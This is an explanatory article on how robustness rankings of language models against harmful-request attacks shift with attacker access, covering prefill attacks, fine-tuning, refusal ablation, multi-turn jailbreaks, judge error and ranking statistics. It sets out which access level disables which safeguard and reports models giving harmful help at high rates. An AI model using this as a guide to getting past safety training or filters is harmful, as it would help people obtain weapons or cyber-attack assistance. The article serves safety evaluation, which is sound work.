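# How the robustness ranking of AI models changes with the attacker's access

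## What attackers can reach and how robustness is scored

In a test that the non-profit research institute FAR.AI published in November 2026, the language model Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) raised that share to as much as 99.4% by writing the start of the model's answer themselves (*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*).

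Some of what large language models learn in training could help a person build a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers therefore add safeguards to stop models from giving harmful help, either by training them into the model or by placing them around it. Testers attack these safeguards and often publish the results as a ranking, from the most robust model to the least. Any such ranking is based on an attacker with particular powers, and the Kimi figures illustrate how far a single model's score can move when those powers change.

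### Four levels of access

An access level is what an attacker can do to a model: chat with it, prefill its answer, fine-tune it, or edit its weights and activations. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes using its weights as it processes text.

Chat access means sending messages and reading replies, with no control over the model's words or parameters. Everyone who uses a chatbot has it, as do customers of an API, the interface through which other software calls a model. API customers can usually also write a system message, which gives the model standing instructions that it receives before the user's text. This still counts as chat access because a system message is input. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) defines a closed model as one that people can reach only through its developer's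 interface. The developer of a closed model decides whether anyone gets more than chat access.

Prefill is text that the user places at the start of the model's answer. A model generates an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on the request x and the answer so far, P(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁). If the attacker fixes the first k tokens, the model starts at token k+1 and continues the attacker's words as if it had generated them. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) explain that this does so much damage because safety training often teaches a model to put refusal words immediately after a harmful request, and an agreeable opening makes those words unlikely.

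Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can prefill it. For API customers, it depends on the provider. In *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, Anthropic once recommended the technique for ordinary purposes such as fixing an output format. According to its current API documentation, models without prefill support return an error. Agno's changelog entry *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) lists Claude 4.6 and later versions among these models. DeepSeek's official API still accepted prefills when FAR.AI tested it in the spring of 2026.

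Fine-tuning access is the ability to train the model further on chosen data, through a provider's service or with downloaded weights. Companies use it to adapt a model to their own terminology or tasks. Closed providers are offering less of this access. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service. Tessl, a software company, dates the notice to early May 2026 and reports that new organisations lost the option first. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, relays that existing customers will also be unable to start new training jobs after 6 January 2027.

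Weight access means having the model's parameters, which gives an attacker every other kind of access and also allows direct edits. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has it, and so would anyone who stole the weights of a closed one. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists leaked models beside open ones for this reason. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activations, either by training or by direct edit. One common direct edit is refusal ablation (hobbyists say "abliteration"), which removes the internal signal associated with refusing, without any training. Other people publish models with this edit already made, so a downloader doesn't have to make it.

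A single model can be offered at several levels of access at once. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model as a chat product and an API, with the weights to follow by 4 November. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 2.8 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can handle. Many people who could legally download the model would therefore need to rent a lot of hardware to run it.

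### More access is not always a stronger attack

Weight access is the only level that includes all the others. A customer of a fine-tuning service, for example, may well have no way to prefill. An attacker with the weights can still choose to only chat, so their best possible attack must be at least as good as the best possible chat attack on the same model. But testers run a limited number of attacks, so the best one they find with weight access can be worse than the best one they find through chat.

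Extra access gave attackers no advantage against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), which reports the success rate and time taken for three attacks. An attack that needed only the user's message took about 15 minutes and worked on 100% of requests. It was a jailbreak (a wording that gets past safeguards) already public for an older DeepSeek model and used unchanged. An attack that also used the system message took about 45 minutes and worked on 99.6%. The prefill attack, which required the most access, took about 150 minutes and also worked on 99.6%.

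Editing a model directly does not always elicit more harmful answers than using a prefill. In their prefill study, Struppek and colleagues also tested refusal-ablated copies of several models, asking each harmful question five times. The ablated copy of Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba, gave harmful answers to 78.2% of requests, while the unedited model did so for 83.8% when attacked with a prefill tailored to it. Changing a model can also take less computation than searching for an effective prompt, at least for an attacker who already has the weights and the machines. Che and colleagues counted the passes through the model that each of their attacks required, and the tampering attacks needed fewer than the leading attacks on the input.

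### Safeguards and the access that disables them

The most common safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. It costs the user nothing and is part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets it too. It works well against plain harmful requests, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every one before the attacks began. A prefill weakens it for the reason given above, and further training can remove it. *Illusory Safety* (2025), another FAR.AI report, describes fine-tuning that removed the refusals from DeepSeek R1 and from the strongest fine-tunable models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

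Some newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and may use it to check the request against a policy. This gives them a chance to recover after a bad start. The best example in the prefill study is GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. When the prefill was placed inside the model's reasoning, the 23 general strategies together succeeded on only 25% of requests. When the attack bypassed the reasoning stage, the success rate was at least 99%. Refusal ablation, which edits the model's weights, had a success rate of 98.3%. This kind of reasoning therefore hinders prefill attackers unless they bypass it, but does little to stop attackers who can edit the weights.

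An external filter is a separate system that screens a model's inputs or outputs. It can catch harmful text whether that text results from a prefill or from fine-tuning, as long as the provider is running the model. The provider can also improve the filter after an attack becomes known. Someone who runs the weights alone has no filter, and the developer cannot fix copies that are already on other people's disks. However, filters and data screening at fine-tuning services are far from perfect. The closed models in *Illusory Safety* lost their refusals despite their providers' moderation systems.

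Developers can also train a model against tampering, for instance by simulating an attacker's fine-tuning during safety training, so that harmful retraining fails or is at least expensive. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, tried nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of which had defences of this or a related type. Every model was compromised by at least one attack that left most of its general ability intact. The same paper cites a review which found that work on such defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, while outside testers put the state of the art at several hundred.

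The remaining option is to remove the dangerous knowledge, so that even a model that complies can offer little help. Doing this after training is called "unlearning". Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to a small Llama model and tested what knowledge remained with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. The original model answered 70% correctly. The most successful method lowered the score to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best attack on the input then raised it only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. Another method kept the score at 36%, but it had left the model unable to write fluently without difficulty. None of the others held up well. The methods had mostly made the knowledge harder to reach rather than removing it.

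Moonshot took a step in this direction with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It said it had reduced the model's cyber-offensive capabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). A compliance rate such as the 99.4% above cannot show whether the reduction worked, because it measures how often the model helps, regardless of how good the help is.

The table shows which safeguards still operate at each level. "Yes" means that the safeguard is present and works against ordinary attempts, though a good jailbreak may still get past it.

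| Safeguard | Chat | Prefill | Fine-tuning through a provider | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes | Weakened | No | No |
| Reasoning about policy before answering | Yes | Partly | Doubtful | No |
| External filter | Yes | Yes, if the provider runs the model | Yes, but attackers have evaded moderation | No |
| Training against tampering | Not its purpose | Not its purpose | Raises the cost at best | Raises the cost at best |
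| Removal of dangerous knowledge | Mostly | Probably, since a prefill adds little knowledge | Mostly no | Mostly no |

Two of the table's cells are inferences. One is the prefill cell for unlearned models, because Che and colleagues did not test prefills on theirs. The other is the fine-tuning cell for policy reasoning, because the evidence on policy reasoning comes only from prefills and direct edits.

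### Attack success rate

Robustness is usually scored by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a stated attack, number of tries and judge. A percentage is nearly meaningless without those details and the set of requests used. The prefill study by Struppek and colleagues specifies all four, which makes it a convenient worked example.

The study's main set of requests is ClearHarm, 179 unambiguously harmful questions, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also used StrongREJECT, 313 prompts that cover disinformation, hate, illegal goods and violence. A model may score differently on the two sets. Most of the requests ask for general information and need little reasoning, so the results may not carry over to specialised technical questions.

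The attack was a prefill, tried with 23 different strategies. Describing it only as a "prefill" would be too loose, because one strategy worked on 19.6% of requests and another on 73.7%, averaged over six recent models.

The *number of tries* matters more than most headlines suggest. Each strategy came in five variants, and a request counted as a success for that strategy if any variant worked:

ASR(a) = (1/|R|) · Σᵣ maxᵥ 1[h(r, a, v) ≥ 0.8]

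Here R is the set of requests, a the strategy, v the variant, and h the judge's score for how helpful the answer was to the attacker, from 0 to 1. The bracket equals 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 if it does not. From this the study derives one figure for the best single strategy and another for an attacker who tries all 23 on every request, which makes 115 tries. Suppose each try has a 2% chance of success and the tries are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 10% with five tries and about 90% with 115. The study therefore also used 115 tries per request when testing the models without prefill. In that condition, DeepSeek-R1 produced a harmful answer to 83% of the requests. If the baseline had been a single try, much of that weakness would have looked like an effect of prefilling.

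Two automated models, the *judges*, scored how harmful each answer was without seeing the prefill. An attack counted as successful only if both scores were at or above the threshold, a cautious rule that lowers the measured success rate. Some models wrote detailed harmful instructions in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. The study counts these cases as successes, which raises the rate. That seems right where the attacker can read the reasoning, but too harsh where a provider hides it. Neither judge checked whether the instructions were factually correct.

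Some robustness figures look like attack success rates but measure something else. Hossain and colleagues report StrongREJECT scores, which grade each answer from 0 to 1 for compliance, specificity and convincingness. Every model scored above 0.74 after its worst attack, but this does not mean that 74% of requests succeeded. They also accept an attack only if the model loses no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without such a limit, a model that had become compliant but incompetent would count as dangerous. Prefills can also make a model less capable. Those that got around GPT-OSS 120B's reasoning lowered its score on a mathematics test by between 10 and 54 points from its usual 96.2%, although many harmful requests call for facts more than for reasoning.

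Another approach is to measure what an attack costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four closed models by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which is one attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The estimates differ by more than a hundredfold. Cost can separate models even when attacks on all of them succeed nearly 100% of the time.

### What can happen to a ranking

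Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 5% of requests under chat access and model B to 30%, so A ranks as more robust. If the rates rise to 40% and 70% when testers repeat the comparison with more access, both models do worse but their order stays the same, and a buyer would still choose A.

If the attack success rates become 98% and 99%, the models are tied at the ceiling, because both fail almost completely even though they differed at another access level. Something like this happened to DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking in the prefill study. Without prefills, Kimi was among the models that refused most reliably, while DeepSeek-R1 was weak. When the attacker could use every prefill strategy, the success rates against both came close to 100%. The chat ranking still holds for attackers who can only chat, but it is irrelevant to an attacker who can prefill, unless the models still differ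 in the resources an attack takes or in how useful the answers are.

If the rates become 80% for A and 50% for B, the ranking has reversed, meaning that A is more robust than B at one access level and less robust at another, by more than measurement error. This is the most serious outcome for anyone who relied on the first ranking, because it would have led them to the worse model. An apparent reversal is also easy to produce by accident. GPT-OSS 120B looks more robust than Qwen3-Next Thinking if the prefill goes into the reasoning of both (attack success rates of 25% and 75% with all strategies), but less robust if the attack on GPT-OSS skips its reasoning (at least 99%). Only the attack differs between these comparisons, not the access level. Showing a reversal between access levels therefore requires the same requests, judge and number of tries on both sides, and a serious attempt to find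 the best attack on each model.

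## When a change in ranking is real

Two equally robust models can have different measured attack success rates, and a small change in how testers run a test can change the ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for comparing these rates. They must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each estimate must be accurate. A medical trial that compared two-year survival with a treatment to three-year survival without it would fail the first condition, and some published comparisons of jailbreaks have the same flaw.

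Chouldechova and colleagues discuss attacks through prompts and leave out attacks on the weights, but both conditions still apply when access changes.

### How far two rankings agree

Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings of the same models. It looks at every possible pair. A pair agrees if the same model is more robust in both rankings, and disagrees if the order swaps. With n models there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, and

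τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / (n(n−1)/2)

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Six models make 15 pairs, so swapping two adjacent models that the rankings had agreed on lowers tau by 2/15, or about 0.13.

This test can show little when only a few models are compared. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so a random second ranking would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching the first exactly and the same chance of reversing it. The two-sided p-value, which is the probability that chance alone gives a result at least this extreme in either direction, is therefore 2/24, or about 0.08, even when the rankings agree perfectly. No result with four models can meet the usual standard of 0.05. Six models have 720 possible orders, and the p-value is 0.017 when one pair of models changes order and 0.056 when two pairs do. A p-value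 above 0.05 means only that the test could not show the rankings to be related, not that a change of access made them unrelated.

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a study from the network company Cisco, provides data for a worked example. The researchers attacked eight open-weight models through chat, with 1,024 single prompts per model and with multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker adapts to the model's replies over a conversation. The two kinds of attack rank 20 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order and seven in the opposite order. The remaining pair, Microsoft's Phi-4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, tied at 6.35% on single prompts. Tau is therefore (20 − 7)/28, or 0.46, and random orders would produce a value that far from zero more than one time in ten.

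Google's Gemma-3-1B is involved in four of the seven swaps. It had the fifth-lowest attack success rate on single prompts (15.33%) but the lowest in conversations (25.86%). Without it, tau for the other seven models rises to 0.67. With so few models, one unusual model can determine whether two rankings look similar.

### Testing one pair of models

Tau also treats every swap alike, whether the models were one point apart or fifty. A claim of reversal is about particular models, so it needs a test of that pair. The standard error of the difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, each measured on n requests, is

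SE = √( p₁(1−p₁)/n + p₂(1−p₂)/n )

A gap of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to be chance. In the prefill study by Struppek and colleagues, the best single strategy succeeded on 74% of 179 requests for one model and on about 90% for some others. The standard error of that gap is 4.0 points, so the 16-point gap is four standard errors and clearly real. For models at 98% and 99%, the gap is one point, or about two requests, and its standard error is 1.3 points, so those models are tied. The standard error formula is rough this close to 100%, but an exact test gives the same result.

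Gaps between models are hardest to detect when scores are near 50%. With 179 requests, the standard error of a gap there is 5.3 points, so models less than about ten points apart have no clear order. Detecting a five-point gap would take about 800 requests.

A reversal counts as real only if the test finds a clear gap at both access levels, in opposite directions. This requirement protects well against false alarms. If two models are equally robust at both levels, chance will produce a clear gap at the first level about 5% of the time and a clear gap the other way at the second level 2.5% of the time, so roughly one pair in 800 will show a false reversal.

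This rule excludes three of the seven swaps in the Cisco comparison. Phi-4 and GLM-4.5-Air, for example, were only 1.1 points apart on single prompts, about one standard error. The other four pairs differed clearly on single prompts, and three of them involve Gemma.

If both models received the same requests, a paired test can detect differences that this formula misses. It removes the effect of some requests being harder to get answered than others by counting only the requests on which the models differ, so its result can vary even when the two success rates stay the same. Suppose attacks succeed on 143 of 179 requests against model A and on 152 against model B, or 80% and 85%. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of 4.0 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. But suppose every request that broke A also broke B. Then the models differ on nine requests, all of which broke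 only B. If the models were equally robust, each of the nine would be equally likely to go against either model, and the chance of all nine going against the same one would be 2/512, or 0.4%.

A paired test needs the result for every request, but most publications give only percentages. Chouldechova and colleagues found that such missing detail often makes it impossible to correct a comparison afterwards. They ran new experiments because the logged data they had were not enough.

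Rankings can also be distorted by test requests that are wrongly labelled harmful. One widely cited set has 160 supposedly harmful requests, ten of them about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared those ten with the OpenAI policy they were supposed to violate and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two harmless questions. Under chat access, a model that sensibly answers harmless questions will look less robust on such a set than one that refuses them. Once an attack makes every model answer everything, that difference disappears, and the change looks like an effect of access.

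### Repeated tries

The chance of at least one success in k independent tries, each with probability p, is 1 − (1−p)^k. With a 1% chance per try, this is about 68% after the 115 tries used in the prefill study, and 98% after 392 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison that credited one jailbreak method with an 89% success rate on a Llama 2 model and a rival method with 31%. The first method produced 392 answers per request from which a success could be picked, while the second produced one. They also sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to a smaller Llama 2 model and sampled 50 answers to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. The best jailbreak in a large earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

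Even if both models get the same number of tries, their ranking can reverse between access levels just because that number changes. Suppose model A has a 1% chance of complying with any request on each try, while model B always complies with 5% of requests and never with the rest. With one try per request, the attacker succeeds on 1% of requests against A and 5% against B. With 115 tries, the attacker succeeds on 68% against A and still 5% against B. The ranking has reversed, although neither the models nor the attacker's access has changed.

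The same reversal appears in Struppek and colleagues' results for plain requests without any prefill. They tested Qwen3-Base 14B, a version of Alibaba's model not yet trained to act as an assistant. In its best group of five tries, it gave harmful answers to 33.5% of requests, compared with 55.3% for the much smaller assistant model Qwen3 0.6B. Over all 115 tries, the base model reached 92.2% and the assistant 74.9%. Both gaps exceed four standard errors. Anyone who compared a five-try chat test with a 115-try prefill test could easily have mistaken this reversal for an effect of prefilling.

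Real tries are also far from independent. DeepSeek-R1's rate in the same tests rose from 53.6% with five tries to 83.2% with 115. For GPT-OSS 120B, one of the two judges found harmful answers to 46.4% of requests with five tries and 46.9% with 115, so the extra 110 tries produced a harmful answer to only one more request. The formula therefore cannot convert a score from one number of tries to another. Testers have to run the same number of tries at both levels or publish the whole curve.

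### Errors by the judge

An automated judge makes two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless answer that it counts as a successful attack, and a false negative is a successful attack that it misses. Chouldechova and colleagues show how these errors shift the expected score for a single try:

expected score = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true attack success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is its false-positive rate. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. For the first model, the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of harmless answers, which gives a measured success rate of 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives 60%. A fair comparison therefore requires the judge to have the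 same TPR and the same FPR on both models, not just the same overall accuracy.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compares the automated judge used for FAR.AI's public leaderboard of closed models with human labels on 600 answers. The judge's false-positive rate was 2.3% and its false-negative rate was 23.6%. If these rates held for every attack, an attack that truly worked on half of all requests would score 39%, and one that worked on 90% would score 69%. To reach the leaderboard's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests. In practice the judge probably misses fewer successes when an attack is strong, since the testers found plenty of attacks above the threshold. But the missed successes still make models look more robust than they are.

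For a ranking, it matters more whether the errors differ between models:

| Model | False positives | False negatives | Real successes in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6% | 24.7% | 85 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.0% | 23.0% | 161 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% | unknown | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | unknown | 0 |

The judge's errors nearly cancel out when Gemini and Grok are compared. If attacks truly succeeded half the time, both models would score about 40%. The sample is small, though, so a difference of more than ten points between their false-negative rates could have gone undetected. The labelled answers for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 contained no real successes, so we don't know how many the judge would miss. Timm and colleagues conclude that judge errors do not affect the comparison between models. Their data support this well for Gemini and Grok, but it is only a plausible assumption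 for the other two.

The judge's errors differ more between subjects. It missed 33.3% of real successes in biology but only 11.4% in cyber attacks. An attack that actually worked on 90% of requests in both subjects would score about 60% in biology and 80% in cyber, so it would count as a universal jailbreak only in cyber. Testers who use biology requests at one access level and cyber requests at another can therefore find a difference between the levels that comes from the judge's errors.

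The human labels are not perfect either. Timm and colleagues had people review the 84 answers on which the judge and the human disagreed, without showing them the earlier verdicts. This lowered the false-negative rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. They did not recheck the answers on which the judge and the human had agreed, so any mistakes the two shared are still in the figures.

Changing the judge can by itself reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment in which a rule-based judge gave the same attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. The two judges used by Struppek and colleagues also produce opposite rankings of two models on plain requests without a prefill. With the first judge, the rate of harmful answers was 7.8% for GPT-OSS 120B and 15.6% for a small DeepSeek-R1 model. With the second, the rates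 were 46.9% and 27.4%. Both gaps are larger than two standard errors.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four common judges with human labels for answers from four open-weight models under five attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. Their accuracy also depended on which model had written the answer. One judge correctly judged 45% of a Llama model's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of a Gemma model's. These figures describe hard cases, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. Judges would do much better on a sample that included ordinary refusals, but reported success rates count only the flagged answers.

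False positives also accumulate over repeated tries. If a model never complies but a judge wrongly flags 2.3% of its answers, independently each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 115 tries is 93%. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate sampled a very large number of answers per request. It fell to last place once the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that were actually harmful. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers to a request before counting it as a success. Requiring two judges to agree, as Struppek and colleagues did, also helps if the judges make different mistakes. Under that rule, GPT-OSS 120B scored only 0.6% after 115 tries without a prefill, so the two judges must very rarely have raised the same false alarm for that model.

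### Compressed models and unequal effort

Large models often run in quantised form, with each parameter stored in fewer bits. This saves memory but changes the parameters slightly, which may change how the model handles a borderline request. Struppek and colleagues ran most models at 16 bits per parameter, GLM-4.7 at eight, and DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking at four. They did not run the same model at several precisions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

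Compression is a minor concern when each model is compressed the same way at both access levels, because it could reverse the ranking only if its effect depended on the attack. The risk is greater when testers chat with a model through its developer's API and then fine-tune or edit a compressed copy on their own machines. That copy is a slightly different model and usually lacks the developer's external filters.

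Unequal effort is harder to rule out, because a low success rate may mean only that the testers did not try very hard. In tests by Timm and colleagues, 63 of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. When an experienced tester assembled the attacks by hand, 385 of 500 were. The tester did not tailor these attacks to particular models, so the comparison between models remains fair. Struppek and colleagues wrote tailored prefills for only two of their models, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3-Next Thinking, because these had resisted the general ones. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the tailored results cannot be compared with the general results for other models.

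Equal effort can mean giving every model the same attack budget, or attacking each one until further work stops helping. An equal budget is easier to check, but it favours models unfamiliar to the testers, since published attacks usually target popular ones.

### Rank changes without a change of access

Even a careful test will show some reordering when the attack changes but the access level stays the same. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, measured this for 15 closed models. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and about 466 multi-turn attacks, all through ordinary chat access. The table shows the eight entries that moved by more than 15 points, plus Claude Opus 4.5. Grok 4.1 Fast counts as two of the 15 models because they tested it with reasoning on and off.

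| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
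| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite rose from twelfth place on single prompts to first in conversations. It did far worse than GPT-5.4 on single prompts but far better in conversations, and this reversal is real, though the attacker's access did not cause it. The multi-turn gap between the two models is 17 points, with a standard error of about 2.4 points if every attack counts separately. However, the attacks came from only about 97 conversations per model, and attacks within a conversation may succeed or fail together. Counting each conversation once raises the standard error to about 5.2 points, and the gap is still more than three times the standard error.

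Other differences in the study are too small to rank the models. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and the two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, had multi-turn rates between 11.16% and 13.53%.

The number of turns may not explain all of the change in ranking. Conley and Chang chose prompts partly because they were known to work, and the subjects may not have had the same weight in the two tests. They also took the success labels from Cisco's testing system without rechecking them, so the labels may have some of the judge problems described above. These limitations hardly matter for a baseline, because comparisons between access levels often include the same differences.

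Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate was 45 points lower with reasoning on than with it off. Turning reasoning on moved Grok from behind Gemini 3 Pro to well ahead of it. A ranking that lists "Grok 4.1 Fast" is therefore ambiguous unless it includes the reasoning setting.

Reasoning can also raise the measured rate of harmful responses. When Struppek and colleagues sent plain requests to Qwen3 32B, it gave harmful responses to 65.9% of them with reasoning and 8.9% without. The rates for the smaller Qwen3 8B were 41.9% and 17.3%, so it had the lower rate only when both models used reasoning. One likely reason for the higher rates with reasoning is that the study also counts harmful text in the reasoning itself. Whether reasoning makes a model look safer therefore depends partly on which text the tester checks.

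Models in a single ranking are sometimes run at different reasoning settings. Timm and colleagues first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning and ran the other models at high or very high. They expected more reasoning to make attacks harder, yet these two models were still the most robust. If that expectation is right, the setting cannot explain their lead. If the least robust models had received the lower setting instead, the result would have been hard to interpret.

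A change in ranking can be attributed to access only if it is larger than the changes that occur when access stays the same. In the comparison of eight open-weight models, going from single prompts to conversations reversed the order of a quarter of all model pairs. If prefilling also reversed a quarter of the pairs, it would have changed the ranking no more than a longer chat does. Testers can measure this baseline by running at least two different attacks at each access level. If the rankings from two chat attacks agree with each other no better than they agree with a ranking from prefill attacks, there is no evidence that access caused the reordering.

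It also helps to score each model by the worst result that any chat attack achieved, because an attacker who can chat will use either a single prompt or a conversation, whichever works better on that model. On this measure GPT-5.4 scores 24.68% and Nova 2 Lite 34.05%, so the order is again the one from single prompts. A prefill or fine-tuning result that reverses this worst-case order is much stronger evidence of a real change in ranking than one that reverses the order from a single chat test.

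## Rankings under chat and under prefill

A chat test scores a model on two things at once: how often it starts to comply with a harmful request, and how often it carries on once it has started. With a prefill, the attacker writes the start, so only the carrying on is left to measure. As a rough approximation,

chat success rate ≈ a × c

prefill success rate ≈ c

where a is the chance that the model opens its answer by agreeing, and c is the chance that it gives harmful help after such an opening. The approximation ignores answers that open with a refusal and then help anyway, and it treats the attacker's opening as if it were the model's own.

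Much refusal training makes refusal words likely at the start of the answer. This lowers *a*, the probability that the model begins to comply, but need not lower *c*, the probability that it continues once it has begun. A model can therefore have an excellent chat score with *a* close to zero and *c* close to one. Two models with the same *c* are equally robust under prefill, however far apart their chat scores are. If the model with the better chat score has the higher *c*, it ranks below the other under prefill.

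### Fifty models with and without a prefill

The prefill study that Struppek and colleagues published in February 2026 is large enough to show all of these outcomes. It covers 50 open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot AI, OpenAI and Z.ai. Unless stated otherwise, the rates below are for the 179 ClearHarm requests, and an answer counts as harmful only if both judges classified it as harmful.

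On plain requests, meaning those without a prefill, the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer in 115 tries ranged from 0.6% to 98.3% across the 50 models. With every general prefill strategy available, the share was above 90% for 44 of them, including models at both ends of the plain-request range, so most of the ranking on plain requests disappeared. For models that reason before answering, the prefill figure uses whichever position of the prefill worked better.

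Four of the six exceptions are reasoning models from Alibaba, with rates between 69.8% and 84.4%. The other two are a small Alibaba model without reasoning (85.5%) and a one-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had not trained as an assistant (88.3%). The Llama model may have been too weak to give useful answers more often.

The larger of two Llama 3.1 assistants from Meta was much more robust to plain requests, but the two were about equally vulnerable to prefill attacks. In the best group of five tries on plain requests, the 8-billion-parameter assistant gave harmful answers to 67.0% of requests and the 405-billion-parameter one to 23.5%. With the best prefill strategy for each, the rates were 93.3% and 91.1%, a gap of less than one standard error.

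A prefill can also make a model that refuses almost everything about as vulnerable as one that never learned to refuse. The largest Qwen3-2507 Instruct model answered 0.6% of plain requests harmfully in its best group of five tries, compared with 33.5% for Qwen3-Base 14B, which has no assistant training. The best prefill strategy raised these rates to 87.7% and 89.4%.

Prefilling sometimes separates models that looked equally robust in chat. The three sizes of Qwen3-2507 Thinking had rates of 1.1% to 1.7% after 115 plain requests, too close to rank. With all prefill strategies, the rates were 69.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model, 77.7% for the 30-billion and 84.4% for the 235-billion. The largest model was the least robust, and the gap between it and the smallest was more than three standard errors. In most of the other families, size made little difference.

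### The order of six recent models

Struppek and colleagues chose six large, recent models for their main comparison. The table lists them from most to least robust on plain requests. In the "five tries" columns, the plain figure is the best of 23 groups of five tries and the prefill figure is the best of 23 strategies, so each is chosen from the same number of results.

| Model | Plain, five tries | Best prefill strategy, five tries | Plain, 115 tries | All prefill strategies, 115 tries |
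|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 0.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.6% | 90.5% | 0.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 87.2% | 7.3% | 97.2% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 91.6% | 8.9% | 100% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 73.7% | 16.2% | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.6% | 96.1% | 83.2% | 99.4% |

The prefill figures for GPT-OSS come from attacks that skip its reasoning stage. Its figures without a prefill come from the model with reasoning on, because someone who can only chat can't skip that stage. The study's headline comparison uses a different baseline, in which the researchers left the reasoning stage empty but added no prefill text. On that baseline, GPT-OSS scores 14.5% with five tries and falls from joint first place to fourth. But emptying the reasoning stage requires the same control over the model's answer as a prefill, so the 0.6% measured with reasoning on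 is the right figure for chat access.

With five tries and the best prefill strategies, the models rank as follows, from most to least robust: Qwen3-Next Thinking, GLM-4.7, Qwen3-Next Instruct, GPT-OSS, Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1. The first and last models are the same as in chat, but GLM-4.7 moves from fifth to second. Ten of the 15 pairs keep their order, four swap, and one was tied in chat. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is therefore 0.40, and random orders would give a value at least that far from zero about one time in three. Using the study's own baseline for GPT-OSS raises tau only to 0.47.

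Three of the four swaps pass the test for a real reversal, and all three involve GLM-4.7:

- Kimi-K2-Thinking was 7.8 points more robust than GLM-4.7 on plain requests (2.3 standard errors) and 17.9 points less robust with a prefill (4.6 standard errors).
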